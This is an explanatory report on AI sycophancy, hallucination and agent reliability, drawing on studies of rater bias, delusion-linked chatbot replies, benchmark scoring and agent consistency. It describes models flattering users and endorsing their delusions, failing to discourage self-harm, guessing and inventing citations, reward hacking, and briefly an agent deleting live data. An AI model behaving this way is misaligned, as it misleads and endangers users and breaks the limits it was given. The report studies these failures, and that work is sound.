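Here p is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the agreeing reply, and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model endorses the false belief 40% of the time before training, and raters prefer the endorsement 55% of the time. After training, the model endorses the belief 45% of the time if β is 1, 65% if β is 5, and 83% if β is 10, although the raters' bias is the same in all three cases.

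If raters prefer corrections instead, p is below a half and training reduces agreement. If the model almost never endorses the belief before training, there is little agreement to amplify. The numbers above are only an illustration, since actual scores vary from reply to reply, but Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement in their computational experiments.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked three large collections of human choices between answers for a bias towards agreement. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But in one collection, when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims,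 the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement.

The Meta researchers conclude that their data weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. I think it weakens that explanation less than they suggest, because the amplification Shapira and colleagues describe can occur without a strong preference for flattery. The Meta team didn't test this, because it examined the choices without training a model on them.

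The study tested another possible source of inappropriate agreement, developers' increasing use of a model instead of people to grade answers. The researchers asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the rules rewarded agreement outright, and one favoured avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model with rules that emphasised each value and with rules that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour the opposites. The gap is small, and the team had picked 20 values likely to produce it, but it grew steadily during training. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

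Eight US states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege that the sycophancy of some of its models, along with their imitation of human emotion, is evidence of an effort to manipulate users and build dependency, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The research can't establish what the company intended, but it shows that a model could become sycophantic even if the company wanted only satisfied users. OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 and blamed the flattery on giving too much weight to short-term approval.

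### Why long conversations are more dangerous

The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If those replies treated a delusion as fact, continuing to do so fits the conversation better than suddenly objecting. A safety test with only one worrying message and one reply can't detect this effect of earlier replies.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how a longer chat history affects a model's replies, using real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They took 589 excerpts, usually about 20 messages long, gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, and scored its next reply. They then added earlier messages from the same conversation. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose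 from 30.0% to 41.1%.

Part of the increase could come from bad replies already in the longer text. After adjusting for that, the researchers found that every 100 extra messages raised delusion-linked behaviour by about 4 points and romantic or similar behaviour by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. Sycophancy didn't measurably change with length, so the effect of a long conversation seems to be more specific than making the model more flattering.

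The content of a conversation also affects how often a model wrongly agrees with its user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a long run of unrelated maths, science and coding questions before a message that invited wrongful agreement, the rate of such agreement fell by 1.5 points. A conversation of the same length that revealed a user's personality and circumstances raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, had the largest effect, raising the rate by 7.0 points on average. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Many products now supply such profiles automatically, as "memory", though real ones may be sparser than the invented profiles in the test.

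The models also wrongly agreed 34.2% of the time with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% of the time with users who seemed open to it. This is worrying because a person with a firm delusion is unlikely to invite correction.

University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* reports a related weakness in older models. All seven models in a test gave way to repeated false statements more easily on obscure topics, presumably because their training data covered these less. A model has almost no information about what is happening in a user's home or family, so it may give way easily to false statements about those too.

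### How many users are in distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates these shares of ChatGPT users in a given week. The head counts assume 800 million weekly users, the figure in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
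| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows shouldn't be added together. The estimates are sensitive to small errors because software has to find rare cases among a huge number of ordinary ones. If it wrongly flagged 0.03% of users as possibly psychotic or manic, that would be 240,000 people, or over two-fifths of the number in the first row. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially. Newer models and a different mix of users will also have changed the true shares since then.

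Even perfectly accurate figures wouldn't show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some people turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. The 1.2 million could include people whom ChatGPT made worse, people it helped and people it didn't affect. A share as low as 0.07% doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe either, since harm to a few thousand people would barely change that percentage.

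To separate these groups, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and didn't use the chatbot, or randomly give users different versions and track how they fare. OpenAI could run the second kind of study more easily than anyone else, because it decides which version each user gets.

### Evidence that chatbots can help

In 2025, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published one such randomised trial. It tested Therabot, a chatbot they had built as a treatment and trained on therapy conversations written with experts. They assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, or at high risk of one, to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptoms fell more than twice as much in the Therabot group as in the waiting-list group.

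This is evidence of benefit, but people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which tends to make any treatment look better. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in. A general chatbot has neither that supervision nor training designed for the purpose, so the result can't be applied to ChatGPT or Character.AI. It still counts against the idea that talking to a machine about depression is harmful in itself.

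### Do the remedies work?

By late 2026, companies and lawmakers had tried several remedies. OpenAI retrained its default model with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It also expanded referrals to crisis lines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. The company estimated that replies that fell short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common in the areas it targeted.

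The clinicians found a smaller improvement. In their ratings of difficult conversations, the new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, whereas the company's estimate compared it with an earlier GPT-5. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies, so even experts don't fully share a standard for a good reply.

Moore and colleagues provide an outside check. They replayed their harmful conversations to several models, and about half of GPT-4o's replies (50.3%) showed delusion-linked behaviour. The later GPT-5.4 did much better, at 15.6%, though GPT-4o had done worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo (32.3%). Other companies' models varied a lot, and some scored higher than GPT-4o, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.1%) and one version of Grok 4.20 (about 70%). The scores come from an AI judge that matched human judgments 78% of the time, so small differences mean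 little.

A model that avoids one kind of harm may still do badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed delusion-linked behaviour in only about 13% of replies, but discouraged harm in just 5%. GPT-5.4 helped with harm in fewer than 1% of replies but discouraged it in only 63%, which was among the best results. This difference may explain why OpenAI reports over 95% reliability in difficult long conversations while outside researchers find many faults. The company's published example concerns requests for self-harm instructions, and a model can refuse those every time without trying to talk the person out of self-harm.

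The replay method could make newer models look worse than they are, because it starts them partway through conversations that other models had already led astray. A model that objected at the start might have prevented the spiral. Neither this test nor OpenAI's measures whether fewer users come to harm.

Less evidence supports age checks. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, and OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour in early 2026. These steps could protect children if the checks are accurate, but they wouldn't have helped the Californian man with bipolar disorder.

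Limits on companion and therapy products have gaps as well. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users, including referral to crisis services. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These bans can remove products that advertise treatment, but people can still describe their symptoms to a general chatbot.

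Losing a companion chatbot may also put users at risk. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) it told users that the platform would close if no buyer offered to keep it running. The service had more than 20 million monthly users, according to Pennsylvania's complaint. If it closed, users who depend on a character would lose it, even if they had no one else to talk to.

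## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

Sycophancy can explain why a chatbot repeats a user's false belief, but models also state falsehoods when the user has no preferred answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

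"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the first stage of training makes some falsehoods statistically unavoidable, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how people explain its products' mistakes, but anyone can check the proof of the first claim.

### Why writing is harder than judging

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. In effect, it learns a probability for every possible text, and it writes by drawing from those probabilities. Kalai and his co-authors asked how often such a model would write something false even if everything in its training data were true.

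They compared writing with an easier task, a quiz they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the statements in the quiz are valid ones from the same source as the training data, and half are plausible errors picked at random. The player has to tell them apart. Any language model can play, by counting a statement as valid if its probability is above a fixed cut-off. In its simplest form, the theorem is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

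- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz statements that the model misclassifies.
- |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of plausible errors. There are usually many more ways to be wrong than right, so this ratio is small. The quiz's cut-off is 1/|E|.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the source of the training data.

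Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of the quiz, there are 100 plausible errors for every valid statement, and δ is two percentage points. Then at least 17% of what the model writes is false.

The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the quiz. The model can rate a false statement above the cut-off, which means it writes that statement with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice the statement's probability of appearing in the quiz. It can also rate true statements below the cut-off. A calibrated model gives everything below the cut-off about as much total probability as it has in real text, where all of it belongs to true statements. But the model gives each of those true statements at most 1/|E|, so together they account for little of the total, and the rest goes to false statements. Because true statements make up only half of the quiz, the model's probability of writing these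 false statements is roughly twice its probability of making this second mistake on the quiz.

Hallucination depends on whether the truth follows a pattern. Spelling does, so models rarely misspell words. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to sorting photographs of pets. Software can learn to separate cats from dogs, but no software could sort the photographs by the pets' birthdays. The proof doesn't depend on the model producing one word at a time, which people often blame for hallucination.

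### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the theorem implies that the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Kalai and his co-authors call this share the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Birthdays that appear only once in the training data, called singletons, matter because they can be used to estimate how much is missing from it, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five mentions of a birthday so far is of a person who appears only once, then about one in five future mentions will be of someone who hasn't appeared at all. A calibrated model still produces dates for these people about as often as real text would, and each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The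 result would therefore hold even if the model remembered every birthday it had read only once.

The full bound subtracts a few corrections from the singleton rate, s:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers per question and N is the number of training examples. With 364 wrong dates, the first correction is about half a percentage point. With 100 million examples, the second is about 1.5 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% if the model is perfectly calibrated. With only a million examples, that minimum falls to about 8%. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. A matching result shows that a calibrated method can reduce the error rate to roughly the singleton rate, so for large collections the lowest achievable error rate is close to 20%.

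An earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) covered only this kind of fact and did not include users' questions or "I don't know" as an answer. The 2025 version includes both.

The singleton rule fits facts about capitals and celebrities, which appear many times and which models rarely get wrong, but it fits citations badly. An article's title usually appears on its author's website, in other articles and in databases, so few citations should be singletons. Yet invented citations are the largest group of malfunctions in recent incident records. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that appeared in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. That is plausible, and the general theorem allows for it, since a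 model that can't tell real references from fake ones will write fake ones. But the theorem doesn't predict how bad a given model will be.

### What the theorem assumes

Some of the proof's assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice. For example, the proof assumes that the training data contains no errors, but real data contains many, and models learn some of them.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the model is calibrated. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but this is consistent with the theorem because its δ, the measure of miscalibration, would be enormous. The same is true of a program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and declined all others. So the theorem shows that a model can't closely match the statistics of human writing, go beyond the facts in its training data and also avoid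 falsehoods, but it doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because it tends to scale the probabilities above the cut-off up or down whenever that would improve the model's predictions. Post-training serves other goals and can undo this calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

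This limits what the theorem can explain about products. It gives a minimum error rate for a kind of model the public rarely uses, and it permits any error rate, including zero, for a finished chatbot. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. There is now some evidence that the theory describes real behaviour. Experiments by Miao and Kearns, cited in the Nature version, largely confirm the relation between hallucination, singletons and calibration. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, derives a weaker condition for hallucination that researchers can estimate directly, whereas they can estimate miscalibration and the share of missing facts only indirectly.

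### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise make something up. Kalai and his co-authors argue that developers' tests discourage this. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for no answer. A model asked for someone's birthday therefore has a small chance of earning a point if it guesses, and no chance if it says "I don't know."

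In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The model is told to give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" may well score lower than a made-up answer.

AI graders also miss falsehoods. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested graders on pairs of medical answers, one correct and one hallucinated. Qwen3-14B, using a generic marking scheme, gave the hallucinated answer the higher score in 16% of the easy pairs and 22% of the medium ones. Developers who train a model on such grades would sometimes reward it for hallucinating.

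OpenAI illustrates the incentive with the results of two of its small models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Oumi later used to test Google.

| Result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

By accuracy alone, the older o4-mini is slightly better, though it is wrong almost three times as often.

The Nature version adds a second test. In a new run, GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 20.8% of the questions and o4-mini to 76.8%. When the researchers told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's error rate rose to 76.7%, close to o4-mini's 79.3%, and its correct answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, was hardly more accurate than o4-mini when both had to guess. It made fewer errors without that instruction because it declined to answer most of the questions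 it would have got wrong.

This is good evidence that guessing and ignorance are separate problems, but it doesn't establish that benchmarks cause the guessing. Developers can reward their models however they like in private, and OpenAI evidently made GPT-5-mini more cautious without any change to the benchmarks. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a similar criticism. The 2025 paper names both a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive to answer anyway, but has no experiment that separates the two.

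### A price for wrong answers

As a remedy, Kalai and his co-authors propose that AI benchmarks take off points for wrong answers and state the penalty in each question. Earlier versions of the American SAT took off points for wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have done so too.

The tester picks a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

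p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's probability of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary scoring, the same guess averages +0.6.

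| Threshold (penalty) | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 (1 point) | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 (3 points) | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 (9 points) | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

No single confidence threshold for answering suits every question. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but a wrong guess about an elevator's weight limit could kill someone. The researchers therefore want each question to state its threshold. Otherwise, a cautious model and a bold one can both lose marks because they weren't given the threshold.

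With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored −4 per hundred questions on the first SimpleQA results, and o4-mini −51. The more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini is far ahead, but it would still have done better by answering nothing, because more of its answers were wrong than right.

### Would new scoring be enough?

The Nature version tested the remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers added a safeguard in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered the accuracy of all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 36% for Grok, so a company that looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score.

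The models also abstained more often when the questions stated higher penalties, which is encouraging. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard. They were too confident to follow the rule well, and telling a model the penalty for an error doesn't help it estimate whether its answer will be wrong.

Smaller models did much worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters, and found that their abstention rate depended on the prompt's wording and hardly at all on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75 they abstained on 20% of questions, which rose to 91% when Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but their abstention rate moved by less than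 one point with the extra line and fell slightly without it.

Moon then trained one of the models to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training, it should have answered more questions than at 0.5, but it answered 17% compared with 31%. Its caution was also easily undone. At a threshold of 0.75 it answered 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. Training with four thresholds instead of two fixed the first problem but not the second.

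These results come from small models, and the training experiments mostly used one recipe, so larger models may still be able to learn the rule. Moon also cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained for one fixed penalty did well at high penalties. Training a medical chatbot to always be cautious may be easier than training a general one to adjust its caution to each question.

Even perfect training of this kind would not eliminate every falsehood. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that not every wrong answer is a guess, since models also repeat common human misconceptions. If a mistake appears many times in the training data, the model can assign it a high probability, and a penalty for answering when unsure won't prevent the model from repeating it.

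### What users give up

Declining to answer also withholds some correct answers. In the GPT-5-mini test, it withheld about six correct answers per hundred questions and about 56 wrong ones, a trade most people would probably accept. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check that compares two answers removed about 19 wrong answers per hundred, but also 10 correct ones. That trade is much less attractive for someone settling a bet, but still good for someone checking a drug dose.

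Users notice immediately when a chatbot fails to answer, but an invented answer seems helpful until somebody checks it. A company whose chatbot often says "I don't know" therefore risks losing customers to a rival that always answers. There is little direct evidence of how strongly users react, but the WildBench grading scale shows that at least some test designers consider a non-answer a poor answer. If the people who rate answers during training share that view, their ratings will train models to guess, much as raters' slight preference for answers that agree with the user can make models sycophantic.

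Users also rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be, so it has to infer this from the question. Kalai and his co-authors accept that their stated confidence thresholds don't test whether it can. They also note that a model unsure of a precise answer can ask what the user meant, leave out a doubtful detail, or answer "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". A benchmark that marks responses only as right, wrong or no answer doesn't give proper credit for any of these.

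SimpleQA probably exaggerates how much less useful a model would be in everyday use if it declined to answer when unsure, since a well-calibrated model would have less reason to decline the kinds of questions people ask most often.

### Why search is only a partial cure

Search helps most with the facts that the theorem covers. A model can't recall a birthday that was missing from its training data, but if a search tool finds the right page, the model only has to copy the date. In separate tests on SimpleQA, Google's search-based AI Overviews were wrong about a third as often as the Gemini 3 model behind them.

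A model with search still can't find information that nobody has published. Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about scoring applies equally to models with search. If the search finds nothing and the test gives no credit for "I don't know", guessing is still the better strategy. Search also doesn't help much when the model has all the information it needs but makes a mistake in reasoning or arithmetic.

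A model that uses search has to assess whether a page is reliable, whether it is current and what it says, as well as whether a statement is true. It can get any of these wrong. Google's summary about Yo-Yo Ma was false because the system failed to use a source it had linked to, while the outdated deadline for Arizona voters probably appeared because a system failed to detect that a source was old.

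Researchers distinguish factuality errors, which contradict real-world facts, from faithfulness errors, which contradict the text or instructions given to the model. An answer based on an outdated page can be faithful and still false. A confidence threshold does little to prevent this, because an official-looking page that states an old deadline is good evidence for the wrong answer. Better sources would help more. OpenAI addressed this problem when it decided to supply ChatGPT with voting information compiled with election officials, but someone has to keep such a collection up to date, and nobody can do that for every subject.

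### How much of the guessing is a choice?

Leading models now differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it answered partially or declined to answer. By this formula, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini's 33%.

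In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) and Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) at 4%. At the other end, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) in September, on the previous version of the test.

All three were among the most capable models when they came out, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain a more than tenfold difference. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92%, and OpenAI lowered it in Astra without any loss of accuracy. Together with the GPT-5-mini experiment, this suggests that developers can reduce guessing a lot without first teaching the model more facts. They may not have chosen the higher rates deliberately, since a model can learn to guess from training that rewards something else.

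Whether a model admits ignorance depends partly on whether it can recognise what it doesn't know. This can be easier for a model that knows very little. OpenAI gives the example of a model that knows no Māori, which can simply decline a question in that language, while a model that knows some Māori has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a hallucination rate of only 8%, and an even smaller model was listed at 1% on an earlier version. A model that declined every question would score 0%.

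A low rate is therefore not enough to make a model trustworthy, and a model with a high rate can still give few false answers overall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it must have been wrong on about 12%. That means it guessed wrongly on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer, but those were only 21% of the total.

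Whether that is better than a more cautious model depends on how much harm an error does. A hypothetical rival answers only 60% of questions correctly but gives wrong answers to just 4% of the rest, or 1.6% of all questions. Over 100 questions, with one point for each right answer, Fable scores 67 and the rival about 58 if a wrong answer loses one point. If a wrong answer loses nine points, Fable scores about −29 and the rival about 46. A pharmacist should therefore want a more cautious model than a student revising for a quiz, or the same model with more cautious settings.

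Companies' own figures are hard to compare with these. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI first published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% later on launch day. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model. OpenAI's and Artificial Analysis's figures can both be accurate, since the tests evidently count different things, but they would give customers very different impressions of the product.

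The scoring has also begun to change. In late 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero on AA-Omniscience, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best scored 13. Artificial Analysis has since added the test to its main index. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that it at the same time dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know". Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark that now gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, however good the rest is.

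Penalizing hallucinations can change which product ranks first. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) ranked AI agents on financial tasks by how well they met the requirements, then ranked them again after deducting points for hallucinated claims. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from first to fourth, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from fifth to first.

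## Why do systems that solve hard problems still fail at simple tasks?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reported that the company's model Claude had helped find the proof. At about the same time, the research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

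A large part of the explanation is that a computer could check the proof, and nothing similar exists for most office work.

### What a checker adds

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. Lean accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and steps already accepted. Claude could therefore make any number of mistakes along the way without damaging the final result. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

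Suppose a model finds the right next step in only 1% of its attempts. If it makes 500 independent attempts, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one is right, and a checker can pick it out. Without a checker, somebody would have to find the right step among 500 plausible ones. A chatbot user sees only one answer and has to decide whether to believe it.

AI-written proofs can still contain errors when they haven't been fully checked. On October 6, OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised 14 others. Presumably the faulty argument had no formal version, since the proof checker Lean would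 have rejected it.

Even Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in. People still have to read that statement and agree that it correctly states the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less work than reading 17 million lines.

Most everyday tasks have only partial checks or none. A program can confirm that an invoice adds up, but not that the customer agreed to the price. Software can be checked more thoroughly, because tests catch many faults, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. Some checks are possible but missing, such as one that would have stopped PocketOS's agent from deleting live data.

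Checkers also affect what models are good at. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works well when a program can mark millions of attempts, but it is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. So models get the most practice at tasks whose errors are easiest to catch, which helps explain why their success on hard tasks is a poor predictor of their success on easy ones.

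### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and reliability is how consistently it does it. A system needs only one successful attempt to prove a theorem, but a product has to work every time somebody uses it.

Two agents can both succeed in 80% of runs but fail in different ways. One might always solve the same 80% of its tasks and always fail the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of solving any task on each run. Running each task once won't distinguish them, but people can learn which tasks not to give the first agent. The second has only a 33% chance of solving a given task five times in a row (0.8⁵), and nobody can tell in advance which run will fail.

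Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to measure this. They divide reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency, or whether repeated runs give the same result. For each task, the main score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The consistent agent above would score 1 and the erratic one 0.36. The researchers also compare the actions and costs of each run.
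- Robustness, or whether performance holds up when conditions change. They divide accuracy under a disturbance by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The disturbances are tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability, or whether the agent can tell when it has probably failed. After each task it states its confidence, from 0 to 1. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between that number and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).
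- Safety, or how much harm failures do. Another model reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules. The score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity.

They average the first three into an overall score but leave out safety, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe among many harmless runs.

The team ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and files, and τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026 and include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose a lot over those 24 months, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

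Newer models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Their stated confidence also matched their average success rate more closely, but on the GAIA benchmark they got no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the 20% of answers that are wrong.

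Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task, which makes their runs vary more. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many were sensitive to rewording. One would expect the reverse from a person. A clerk who can work around a crashed database doesn't usually get confused when a customer says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

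This evidence covers only two benchmarks, with one set-up each, and the τ-bench results use only 26 tasks because the other 24 in the original set contained errors. Removing the faulty tasks made the agents look more accurate and better calibrated, so some apparent unreliability in other studies may also come from faulty tests. The study doesn't include the GPT-6 models or Claude Fable. Capability and reliability also can't diverge indefinitely, since an agent that solved every task in every run would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are well short of that on ordinary work.

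### One curve, two readings

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do. It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Pay professionals to do software tasks and record how long they take.
2. Run the agent six times on each task.
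3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

These lengths are the 50% and 80% time horizons. They measure how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent works on its own, since agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do.

A model's 80% horizon is far shorter than its 50% horizon. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). METR's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes. By March, the 50% figure was about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026); METR had corrected a mistake in its calculations that week.

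The curve METR fits has a simple form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.8. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of roughly 30 seconds. This is an extrapolation. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. But the figure gives a rough idea of how much shorter tasks have to be if users will accept at most one failure in a hundred.

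The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably the 50% horizon, so Astra would have about an even chance of completing such a task for a customer.

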